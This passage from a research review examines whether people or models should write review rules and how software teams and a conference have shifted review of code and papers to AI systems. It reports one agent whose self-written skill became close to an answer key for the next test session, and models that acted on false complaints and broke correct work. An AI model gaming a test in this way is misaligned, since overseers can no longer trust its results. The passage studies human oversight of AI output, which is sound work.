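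The signal also has to be accurate. Gemini was given the arithmetic problems but still broke more solutions than it fixed, and Llama-3's selections were no better than chance even though it was a separate model. The signal does not have to come from a person at the moment of review. In most of these experiments, programs reviewed more accurately than the model judges, though people had written the constraints and answer keys that the programs applied.

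Kumar and colleagues recommend checking every revision with something outside the loop. For example, a team could keep the original whenever the revision fails a check that the original passed. On IFEval, this rule would have prevented all 331 broken constraints, but it would also have discarded some repairs made in the same revisions. The rule works only for requirements that have a check, and there was none for the allowlist entry.

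## Experiments on who writes the rules

No automatic check could catch the missing allowlist entry because nobody had written one. A person supplied the rule in that case, but a model could in principle have done so, and several teams have now tested rules that models wrote, some of them directly against rules from people. These rules take the form of rubrics, context files and skills. (A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one class of tasks.)

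### Rubrics for judging code patches

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google first measured how well people agree on whether a patch really fixes a bug. Three of the researchers independently judged 52 patches for five bugs. All the patches made the failing test pass. Each rater first wrote a rubric from the bug report and the known correct fix. Their verdicts had a Fleiss's kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.31. They disagreed about what had caused the bugs, whether to accept unnecessary changes, and which qualities mattered besides correct behaviour.

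The raters also judged the patches with a colleague's rubric. Each rater's two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, little better than two raters who each used their own rubric (0.19 to 0.39). Two raters who used the same rubric reached 0.53 to 0.84. The verdicts therefore seem to depend more on the rubric than on the rater.

The three raters then went through their disagreements and wrote a template based on what they learned, with sections for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three newcomers who used rubrics written to this template reached an agreement of 0.66. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people who share a faulty rubric will agree on the wrong verdict. But unwritten criteria may explain some of the inconsistency among METR's maintainers.

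In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the template to draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs from the bug's report and known fix. One developer edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts (88%), but the median edit was only 14% of the draft's length, and they added material to three rubrics.

In 31 rubrics, the developers removed requirements that a correct fix didn't have to meet, such as new tests or comments. In 10, they loosened requirements that only a close copy of the known fix would have met. In 9, they corrected factual mistakes, including wrong explanations of the bug.

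Gemini next judged 115 patches for 48 of the bugs, once with the drafts and once with the edited rubrics. Three raters had labelled 44 of the patches valid and 71 invalid, and had settled their disagreements by discussion. With the edited rubrics, Gemini's agreement with these labels rose from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.57, and its reported recall rose from 0.66 to 0.93. Recall here is the share of valid patches that the judge accepts, so the increase means fewer false alarms, not more errors found. The reported rates imply these counts:

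| Rubric | Invalid patches rejected (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's draft | 52 | 15 |
| Draft edited by developers | 49 | 3 |

Editing the draft rubrics cut the false alarm rate from 34% to 7% but lowered the detection rate from 73% to 69%. Most pipelines would benefit from that tradeoff. In the earlier loop example, where revising a correct output breaks it half the time, a reviewer with the draft rubrics' rates would leave about 180 defective outputs per 1,000, compared with about 62 at the edited rubrics' rates.

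The size of the improvement is uncertain because the raters used the edited rubrics when they labelled the patches. Gemini may have agreed with them more partly because it was reading the same rubrics. Labels from people who had seen neither version of the rubrics would allow a fairer comparison, although those people might agree with each other as poorly as the first three raters did.

People had also supplied the template. When Gemini drafted rubrics without it, kappa fell to 0.29. When Gemini judged patches against the known fix with no rubric, kappa was 0.39, about the same as with the rubrics it had drafted from the template. Until the developers edited them, those drafts were therefore no more useful than the fix Gemini had derived them from.

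The developers edited each rubric only once, and a judge can then apply it to any number of patches for the same bug. But each new bug needs a new rubric, whereas the allowlist rule covers every new connection. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how long the editing took.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Shi and colleagues had people improve a model's draft. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in *SkillsBench*, testing instructions that agents wrote for themselves and nobody edited.

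The benchmark has 87 tasks from eight fields, and a program scores each result. Human contributors supplied skills for each task and had to keep the answers out of them. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, the agent must find stations at risk of flooding in US river data. Agents passed it 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% with one that specified the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method.

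On three of the combinations, agents also wrote skills for themselves. In one session, the agent was told not to solve the task, only to read it, inspect the files and write skills using Anthropic's skill-writing tool. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Contributors' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
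| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The contributors' skills raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while the agents' own skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find the causes, chosen mostly because the results differed sharply between conditions. In 10 of 12 such runs on Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills the earlier session had written.

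In Claude Code, the agent sometimes spent the whole run writing the skill. On a task about converting a 3D model, it produced a correct file while preparing the skill, but left the file in a temporary folder because it wasn't supposed to solve the task yet. The run ended before the agent submitted anything.

Other skills stated mistakes as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In later sessions, the agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The contributors' skill for this task warned against assuming millimetres. However, a later version of the scoring program also accepts the millimetre reading, so it is less clear that the agent made a mistake.

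The agents' clearest success was on a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting. A skill written by an agent succeeded on this task, while the contributors' skill failed. The agent had written its skill inside the test environment and had listed the faulty components and the page elements that the scoring program inspects. The skill was therefore close to an answer key for the next session, and was not a reusable rule either.

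These causes only partly explain the loss. A skill the agent never opens should leave the pass rate near its level without skills, not 11 points below. Missing runs could account for at most about three points on Gemini CLI and one on the other two. An earlier version of the paper reported a loss of only about 1.3 points. The evidence that agents' own skills do harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that they help less than the contributors' skills, which led to pass rates 26 to 36 points higher.

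Authorship doesn't explain all of that difference either. The contributors knew the field, while the agent had only the task, its files and whatever it had learned in training. The agent had to write its rules before anyone had attempted the task, whereas a reviewer usually writes a rule after seeing a mistake. Li and colleagues also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which favours the contributors. They screened the task instructions for AI-written text but not the skills, so models may have helped write some of the skills.

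Gains were also smaller when tasks had more skills or longer documentation. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points from them, while tasks with four or more gained 10. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained less than one point. These tasks may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the Google result, where the developers improved the rubrics mainly by cutting them. A team that adds a rule after every mistake will also need someone to remove rules.

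### Small effects in ordinary repositories

Instructions often make little difference, whoever wrote them, unless researchers select tasks on which instructions matter. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already added such a file. Four coding agents each attempted every task with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file.

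Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2. Neither difference was statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the generated files in a direct comparison (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence because it was one of four comparisons. Generated files also made no clear difference on 300 tasks from better-known projects. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

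The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Nearly all the files generated by three of the four models contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner. This is roughly what the data-processing inequality would predict for a summary that a model generates from the repository.

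*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) varied how agents received a project's guidance, not who wrote it. Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks from three projects with no guidance, with the full context file in the prompt, or with separate files to consult when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53% to 56% of its attempts and Codex in 53% to 59%, and the guidance had no clear effect. But with 17 tasks, the experiment would miss even a 30-point effect about 43% of the time.

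In one near miss, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the repository. A reviewer who saw this mistake could still write a rule against it, but the rule would help only if the same mistake recurred.

One of Khatri's context files did change how an agent worked. The file contained a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. This seems to have saved time without affecting the code's correctness, though the comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

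Skills from public collections had similarly small effects. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 of them, each on ten coding tasks that a model had designed to exercise it. Each task ran with and without the skill on four combinations of agent and model. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them. Four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no statistically detectable effect. If no skill had any effect, about five of the 98 would still appear to have one by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so some of the six detected effects may be flukes.

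Two of the six skills had large effects, consistent across all four combinations. The most helpful skill added 17.7 points. All 40 runs with it used a standard library to read configuration settings, while half of the runs without it never used the library and often relied on fragile custom code. The most harmful skill, on running Python tasks concurrently, lowered the result by 17 points.

A different skill, on automated workflows, shows that relevant advice can do damage. The task specified a folder for the new files, but the skill's template used another. The agent followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks, all of which it had passed without the skill.

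The value of a skill also depends on what the agent would do without it. One skill led Codex with GPT-5.4-mini to install a project's testing tools and run the tests in ten of ten tasks, up from four, and raised its score by 41 points. The other three combinations nearly always installed the tools unprompted, so the skill gave them no consistent benefit. A rule can therefore become unnecessary when a team changes its model.

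These studies mostly score code by running tests, so they don't measure much of what reviewers write rules about. The allowlist rule would not have changed such a score, because no test covered the list. Context files might also have prevented some of the rejections that METR's maintainers made over project standards. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore still recommend context files for unusual conventions, if teams test the files first.

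### Rules by models that do help

Models have written useful rules when they had something to work from besides the task and their own knowledge. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence*, used models to build CodeSkillBank, a collection of about a million skills extracted from 19,769 popular GitHub repositories. To check a candidate skill, they had one model try to rebuild the original code from the skill alone and another compare the result with the original. If the skill left out an essential step, the rebuilt code would probably lack it too.

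Human annotators checked samples of the descriptions and judged 92% of those in the final collection accurate, compared with 32% of those the process had rejected. In 57 of 72 comparisons across nine model settings and eight benchmarks, agents did better when they could retrieve skills from the collection. Their average score rose from 42.9 to 47.9.

No person edited these skills, but people had written, debugged and maintained much of the code behind them. The median repository in the candidate pool had 82 merged pull requests, so the source material had probably received a good deal of human review. Tong and colleagues report that skills from tested AI-generated code did about as well as those from human-written code, with pass rates of 93.5% and 93.0%. This suggests that whether the code works matters more than who wrote it, although a person or a model still has to supply the tests. One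 of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, also takes its tasks from past fixes to popular repositories, so a skill extracted from code that already contained one of those fixes would inflate the score.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with skills that other people had published. Claude Opus 4.6 searched a collection of 34,198 public skills, explored the task with the ones it found, and adapted them to fit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, searching and adapting together raised its pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. On SkillsBench, adapting helped much less when the collection contained no relevant skill.

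Liu and colleagues also found that agents overlook good skills written by people. When Claude could choose which of the SkillsBench contributors' skills to open, it opened all of them in only 49% of runs. When the researchers removed those skills from the collection and let Claude search for others, it solved 38.4% of the tasks, compared with 35.4% without skills. Two other models did slightly worse with the skills they found than with none. Some of the difference that Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from whether the agent noticed a skill rather than who wrote it.

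In other methods, such as *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model reads records of earlier attempts at the task, along with feedback such as scores or error messages, and revises the instructions for later attempts. A reviewer does something similar when she turns a mistake into a rule, but these methods need a signal that something went wrong. With no test for the allowlist and no reviewer to comment, the first signal would be a failed call in production. Some of the rules in Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's team did begin with such failures.

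### Criteria that emerge during review

A model that writes rules also needs a definition of a mistake, and reviewers often can't fully give one until they have seen some output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs leads them to add and change criteria. The evidence was a small qualitative study of practitioners using a tool that suggests criteria, so it can show that drift happens but not how common it is.

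In a later example from Shi and colleagues, the developers who edited Gemini's drafts removed requirements such as keeping changes to a minimum, because a correct fix didn't depend on them. Three people then applied the edited rubrics and disagreed on 34 of the 115 patches, in nine cases over unnecessary changes. Gemini's grades differed from the consensus on nine patches for the same kind of reason. Shi and colleagues propose a universal rule that a patch with unnecessary changes is invalid, which restores a requirement they had considered superfluous before the grading.

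They also suggest that people try out a rubric on varied patches before approving it. A team could likewise run a new checklist item on past outputs, where an unreasonable requirement would quickly produce false alarms.

Someone still has to read those verdicts. In a larger run, Gemini rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests. It gave compilation errors as a reason for rejecting five of them, although they had evidently compiled. The cause was a requirement in the rubric to add dependencies for a header file that the patches didn't use. Two developers had thought the rubric looked reasonable, and the researchers found the flaw only when they examined the reasons for the rejections.

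Shi and colleagues hope that the judge will eventually flag its low-confidence verdicts, so that people review only those and their answers are used to revise the rubrics automatically. They haven't tested this, and a judge's confidence may be a poor guide. In 10 of the 25 cases where Gemini disagreed with the raters' consensus, it had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, and such an oversight need not lower its confidence. The raters also overlooked requirements, in 15 of the 34 cases where they disagreed with each other, but three of them had worked independently, so their disagreement exposed the mistake.

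## Records from software teams that shifted review to models

Some software teams have already handed much of their review to models, and their records show what reviewers do in real work. The most detailed account is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a company that sells customer-support software. The company has several hundred engineers and doesn't limit their use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month, which gave nobody credit for reviewing carefully.

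### One company's review queue

The researchers had the history of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, excluding those opened by bots. They also had logs of when each developer used the AI tools Cursor and Claude Code. To estimate the effect of AI on output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' preferred model, AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

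This comparison doesn't cover the shift in review. The figures for that shift are company-wide totals over time with no comparison group, and He and colleagues present them only as description.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
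|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, but there were far more pull requests to review. If the starting percentages hold for early 2025, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests at that time, silently approved 50 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. People commented on about 65 of those 310, silently approved about 155 and left about 100 unreviewed.

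People therefore commented on more pull requests in total than before. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Teams don't seem to have had fewer comments that they could turn into rules.

Some of the rise in silent approvals probably comes from reviewers reading less carefully, though the records can't show how much. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. If reviewers had read twice as many changes, and longer ones, as carefully as before, they would probably have found more to comment on. But some silent approvals may come from careful reviewers who found nothing wrong, or who had nothing to add because an AI reviewer had already raised their points.

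Some of the drop in human review was also deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which reduced delays only by bypassing human reviewers. The slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025, and this threshold then fell. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. People may have been commenting on harder changes by then, which would also keep those merge times high.

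Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less closely than other code. The company labels the pull requests it attributes to AI, and He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

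### Two readings of a flat revert rate

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests over the whole period. He and colleagues also looked for repairs that authors made to AI-written changes soon after merging them, and found no excess.

Quality seems to have held. If lighter human review had let through many serious defects, engineers would have had to undo more of their work, and ten months is long enough for that to show. By the end, AI reviewers were also reading 84% of the changes, and they may have caught defects that people no longer looked for.

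Alternatively, these measures may be too coarse to detect the loss. In the running example, where the human reviewer finds 60% of the errors in what she reads, about 47 errors per 1,000 outputs would escape if she read 89% of them, and about 59 if she read 68%. Even if AI review caught nothing, escaped errors would therefore rise by only about a quarter. If one escaped error in ten leads to a revert, the revert rate would rise from about 0.5% to 0.6% of outputs, and a change in the kind of work could easily hide that increase.

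Now suppose that a model reads 19% of the outputs at first and 84% later, that it finds 55% of the errors in what it reads, and that its misses are independent of the person's. Escaped errors would fall from about 42 to about 32. A roughly flat revert rate is consistent with either scenario.

When the number of pull requests grows quickly, the revert rate's denominator also includes many that are too recent for anyone to have found their faults. The number of reverts per developer did rise, by a factor of about 1.4 at the level of AI use in April 2026, but pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8.

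Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and the records of such fixes are less reassuring. At the same level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, more than those for new features (2.1-fold) or maintenance (1.9-fold). He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They sorted pull requests largely by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which may account for part of the difference. Developers would also clear a backlog of old bugs if an AI tool made fixing them easy.

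The test for follow-up repairs is inconclusive. It measures whether the developer of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 days. Developers did so about five percentage points more often after AI-written changes, but they also opened new features about five points more often, so they seem to have been busier overall. The two increases differed by 0.3 points (p = 0.78).

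However, authors followed about 45% of pull requests with some bug fix in the same repository within a week, and many of those fixes were presumably unrelated to the earlier change. The test also misses repairs by colleagues. More importantly, it compares AI-written changes with other changes from the same months, and both had gone through the same reduced review, so it can't show what happened when people reviewed less of the code.

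He et al. likewise take their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that reverts and follow-up fixes are short-term proxies that miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They also warn that the changes carrying the company's AI label may be safer to begin with. The company's generous budgets and many new repositories made it an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

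### A million pull requests in open-source projects

One company's experience might not be typical. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects on GitHub. They divided each project's history into three eras: before a language model first reviewed a pull request, from then until an AI agent first did, and after that. Agents can look up other parts of the project and run tools, while the earlier models mostly commented on the changed lines. The study included only projects with more than 400 reviewed pull requests in every era.

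The projects fell into three groups by how quickly they adopted AI review. The table compares each group's agent era with its own period before AI review. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Group of projects | Pull requests with AI review, second and third eras | Days to decision per 1,000 lines | Pull requests with a review smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption (46%) | 8%, then 36% | 8.5, down 2.5* | 83.8%, up 2.0 points |
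| Early, heavy use of language models (22%) | 91%, then 93% | 5.4, down 0.1 | 83.6%, up 4.4 points* |
| Rapid adoption of agents (32%) | 19%, then 76% | 10.4, down 4.5* | 81.0%, up 2.5 points |

Decisions became faster in two of the groups, but part of the speed-up may come from how Zhong and colleagues measured it. They divided the time to a decision by the size of the change, so a one-day decision scores 10 days per thousand lines for a 100-line change but 5 for a 200-line change. Larger changes therefore look faster even when the decision takes just as long, and agents tended to review larger changes in the same two groups. Some of the speed-up is probably real, because reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were also less likely to last more than two days, and that measure isn't divided by size.

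The last column concerns code review smells, which are signs in the record of a review that something about the process may have gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues adapted six from earlier work on human reviewers:

- Sleeping review: the decision takes more than two days.
- Review buddies: one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests.
- Large changeset: the change exceeds 500 lines.
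- Ping-pong: reviewers request changes more than three times.
- Missing context: the description is empty or lacks a linked issue or other background.
- Lack of review: nobody but the author takes part.

None of these smells is a defect in the code. More than 80% of pull requests had at least one smell before any AI reviewer was introduced, so a smell is weak evidence of an unusual failure.

The increase in smells came mainly from "review buddies", where one reviewer handles most of an author's changes. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request automatically meets that definition. In the two later eras, this smell appeared in 16% of pull requests reviewed only by people, 60% of those involving a language model and 53% of those involving an agent. The difference is partly an artefact of the definition, but it also reflects a real problem, because a single model that reads everything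 will miss the same kinds of error every time. However, a colleague who reviews most of an author's work may also be the person who knows it best.

The last smell also counts an AI reviewer as a reviewer, so a project that replaced every human reviewer with a model would show no lack of review. The study's conclusion that decisions became faster but quality did not improve therefore means only that these signs of a poor process did not become rarer. It provides no evidence on whether more errors got past review.

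In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. Under He and colleagues' definition, this would count as a substantive review because a person wrote a comment. Their figure of 21% may therefore overstate how often people examined the code closely.

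Reviews in which people commented first and a language model commented later took longer than reviews by people alone, and had a median of four human comments instead of two. The model's comments may have caused extra discussion, or difficult changes may have led to longer reviews and so more chances for the model to comment.

### Whether developers act on the comments

Many evaluations of AI reviewers in use count how often developers adopt their suggestions or change the code after a comment. These counts are a poor measure of whether the comments are correct. They are easy to extract from a project's history, though, and have some value because a tool whose comments everyone ignores isn't improving the code.

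Developers may ignore a correct comment because the fault is too minor to delay a release, or they may fix the fault in a way that the matching method fails to recognise. They may also act on a wrong comment because complying can take less effort than arguing. If a coding agent handles the comments, the adoption rate partly measures how compliant the agent is. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, writing models acted on false complaints and broke correct work.

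Adoption rates are also hard to compare between people and models, because a colleague can withhold approval until the author deals with her comment, while the author can usually dismiss a bot's comment without consequences. People's suggestions would probably be adopted more often even if both were equally accurate. A fair comparison would have to hide who made each suggestion or have someone else judge whether it was right.

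The adoption rate is at best a rough measure of precision, and even a perfect rate would not show how many errors the reviewer missed. A team deciding whether to remove a person from review also needs the detection rate.

Teams that act on many of an AI reviewer's comments don't necessarily work faster. Zhong and colleagues cite a study by Cihan and colleagues in which developers resolved a high share of such comments, but pull requests may have taken longer to close.

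Experiments at Meta suggest that AI output can add to reviewers' work because they feel responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that drafts fixes in response to reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see these drafts, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each change (p = 0.029). The extra time disappeared when the team hid the drafts from reviewers by default and showed them only to the code's authors. These reviewers were evidently not approving everything unread, and counting adopted drafts would not have revealed the extra time they spent.

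### Meta's low-risk changes

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the lines of code in each change landed by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier. They attribute over 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though the paper doesn't give the figures. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

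Meta responded with the RADAR system mentioned earlier. A change must first pass fixed rules about its source and the files it touches. A separate program then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify by default, but approved types of automated change can qualify if they are in the safest 50%. A language model then reads the code and must classify it, with high confidence, as containing only safe kinds of change. A change that fails any of these steps goes to a person. Some mechanical edits skip the steps because people have already approved the program that makes them.

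RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, their revert rate was one-third as high and their production incident rate was one-fiftieth as high.

Selection could explain much of the difference that these ratios show, because Meta had chosen changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of incidents, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if both groups received identical review. Meta's actual selection used stricter thresholds and several further filters. The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because they count every change it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't land.

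According to a footnote, domain experts went through the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If this is right, skipping human review on these changes did not reduce safety. But the footnote's wording is unclear, and it is hard to judge after the fact what a reviewer would have noticed. Adams and colleagues also note that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that some reverts are only precautionary.

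The evidence on speed is harder to use. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower for changes without a human reviewer than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

People still do much of the work in this arrangement, but they do it before a change is written. They decide which kinds of change are safe and which files are off limits. They can also permanently block a type of automated change after it causes an incident, and such a block is a rule in this report's sense. RADAR's record therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if Meta removed those people too.

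### Open repositories for AI research

AI developers are among the heaviest users of AI coding tools. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 open repositories from 224 organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews that took place within eight weeks of a pull request's submission.

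People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally instead of each pull request, so it is weak evidence that people are less likely to review code because AI wrote it.

Suppose, for example, that 20 people submit AI-written pull requests, and one of them submits half of the total. Colleagues review 64% of hers and 80% of everyone else's. The review rate across all the pull requests is 72%, which is 8 points below the usual 80%, but the average of the 20 contributors' individual rates is 79.2%. The typical contributor's AI-written code is reviewed at the usual rate, and the gap comes from one prolific person, who might be a senior maintainer with permission to merge her own work.

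The pooled figure is still the relevant one for the codebase, since users run the unreviewed code no matter who wrote it. But the remedy depends on what caused the gap. If colleagues treated AI-written code more leniently in general, a project would need to change its reviewing habits, whereas if a few people caused the gap, it needs to limit what those people can merge alone.

Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, apparently with the help of automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Part of that drop came from changes in which repositories were active, since the rate was 40% among those active throughout. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone, so the figure measures review of mass submissions, not of AI use specifically.

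Comments declined more than reviews did. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The second group probably contains some AI-written code too, since the researchers could identify AI use only where it left a trace.

Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention. But the median regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two figures puts total commentary between about the same as before and 30% higher. This is only a rough check, because the figures cover different groups of pull requests. Still, it matches the company that He and colleagues studied, where the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the amount of code multiplied. In both cases, people seem to have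 had a roughly fixed capacity for commenting, which they spread over much more code.

### What the records can establish

Records like these are the best evidence on how much people review in practice, which an experiment with paid participants can't show. They also indicate that shifting review to models is unlikely to lead quickly to disaster in companies that have good tests and can easily undo changes. They are much weaker evidence on whether a model reviewer finds as many errors as the person it replaces, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random.

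The direction of the resulting bias varies. Meta gave its automated reviewer the safest changes, which makes it look better than it is. In many of the open-source projects, agents tended to review larger changes, which may make them look worse than they are. At the company with the productivity target, AI review spread while the coding models improved, code changes grew larger and reviewers became busier, so a trend over time reflects all four developments. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences, so it can't account for a reviewer's unrecorded hunch that a change looks dangerous, even though that hunch affects who reads the change.

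Meta's records could support a stronger comparison. The company once relaxed its main risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify for automatic handling, up from 25%. Many changes between the 25% and 50% levels would have gone to a person before the switch and to RADAR afterwards, with similar predicted risk in both periods. Comparing their incident rates before and after would come much closer to isolating what the human reviewers had contributed. Adams and colleagues report only that RADAR's overall record stayed good. They give no separate figures for these changes and no statistical test of the threshold's effect.

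## Trials in peer review, literature screening and clinical notes

Software teams can test a change before releasing it and revert it afterwards, but a journal editor or a physician signing a note has no test suite, so more depends on whoever reads the text. Researchers have tried using models as readers in several such fields. Most of these trials add a model to the existing human reviewers, so they don't directly show what would happen if the model replaced a person.

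### AI reviews at a conference

The human standard in peer review is unreliable. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently judge about 10% of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A model that disagrees with a committee's verdict may therefore be no worse than a second committee.

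*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. All 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate passes, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, contained no scores and replaced no human reviewer.

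Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. A positive number in the table means they rated the AI reviews better.

| Aspect of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
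| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not dwelling on minor issues | −0.38 |

The overall comparison may unfairly favour the AI reviews, because different mixes of people rated the AI and human reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may be harsher on any review, since it criticises their work. This can't fully explain the result, because authors also preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did. But the survey measured opinions, and nobody checked whether the technical errors in the AI reviews were real.

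About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

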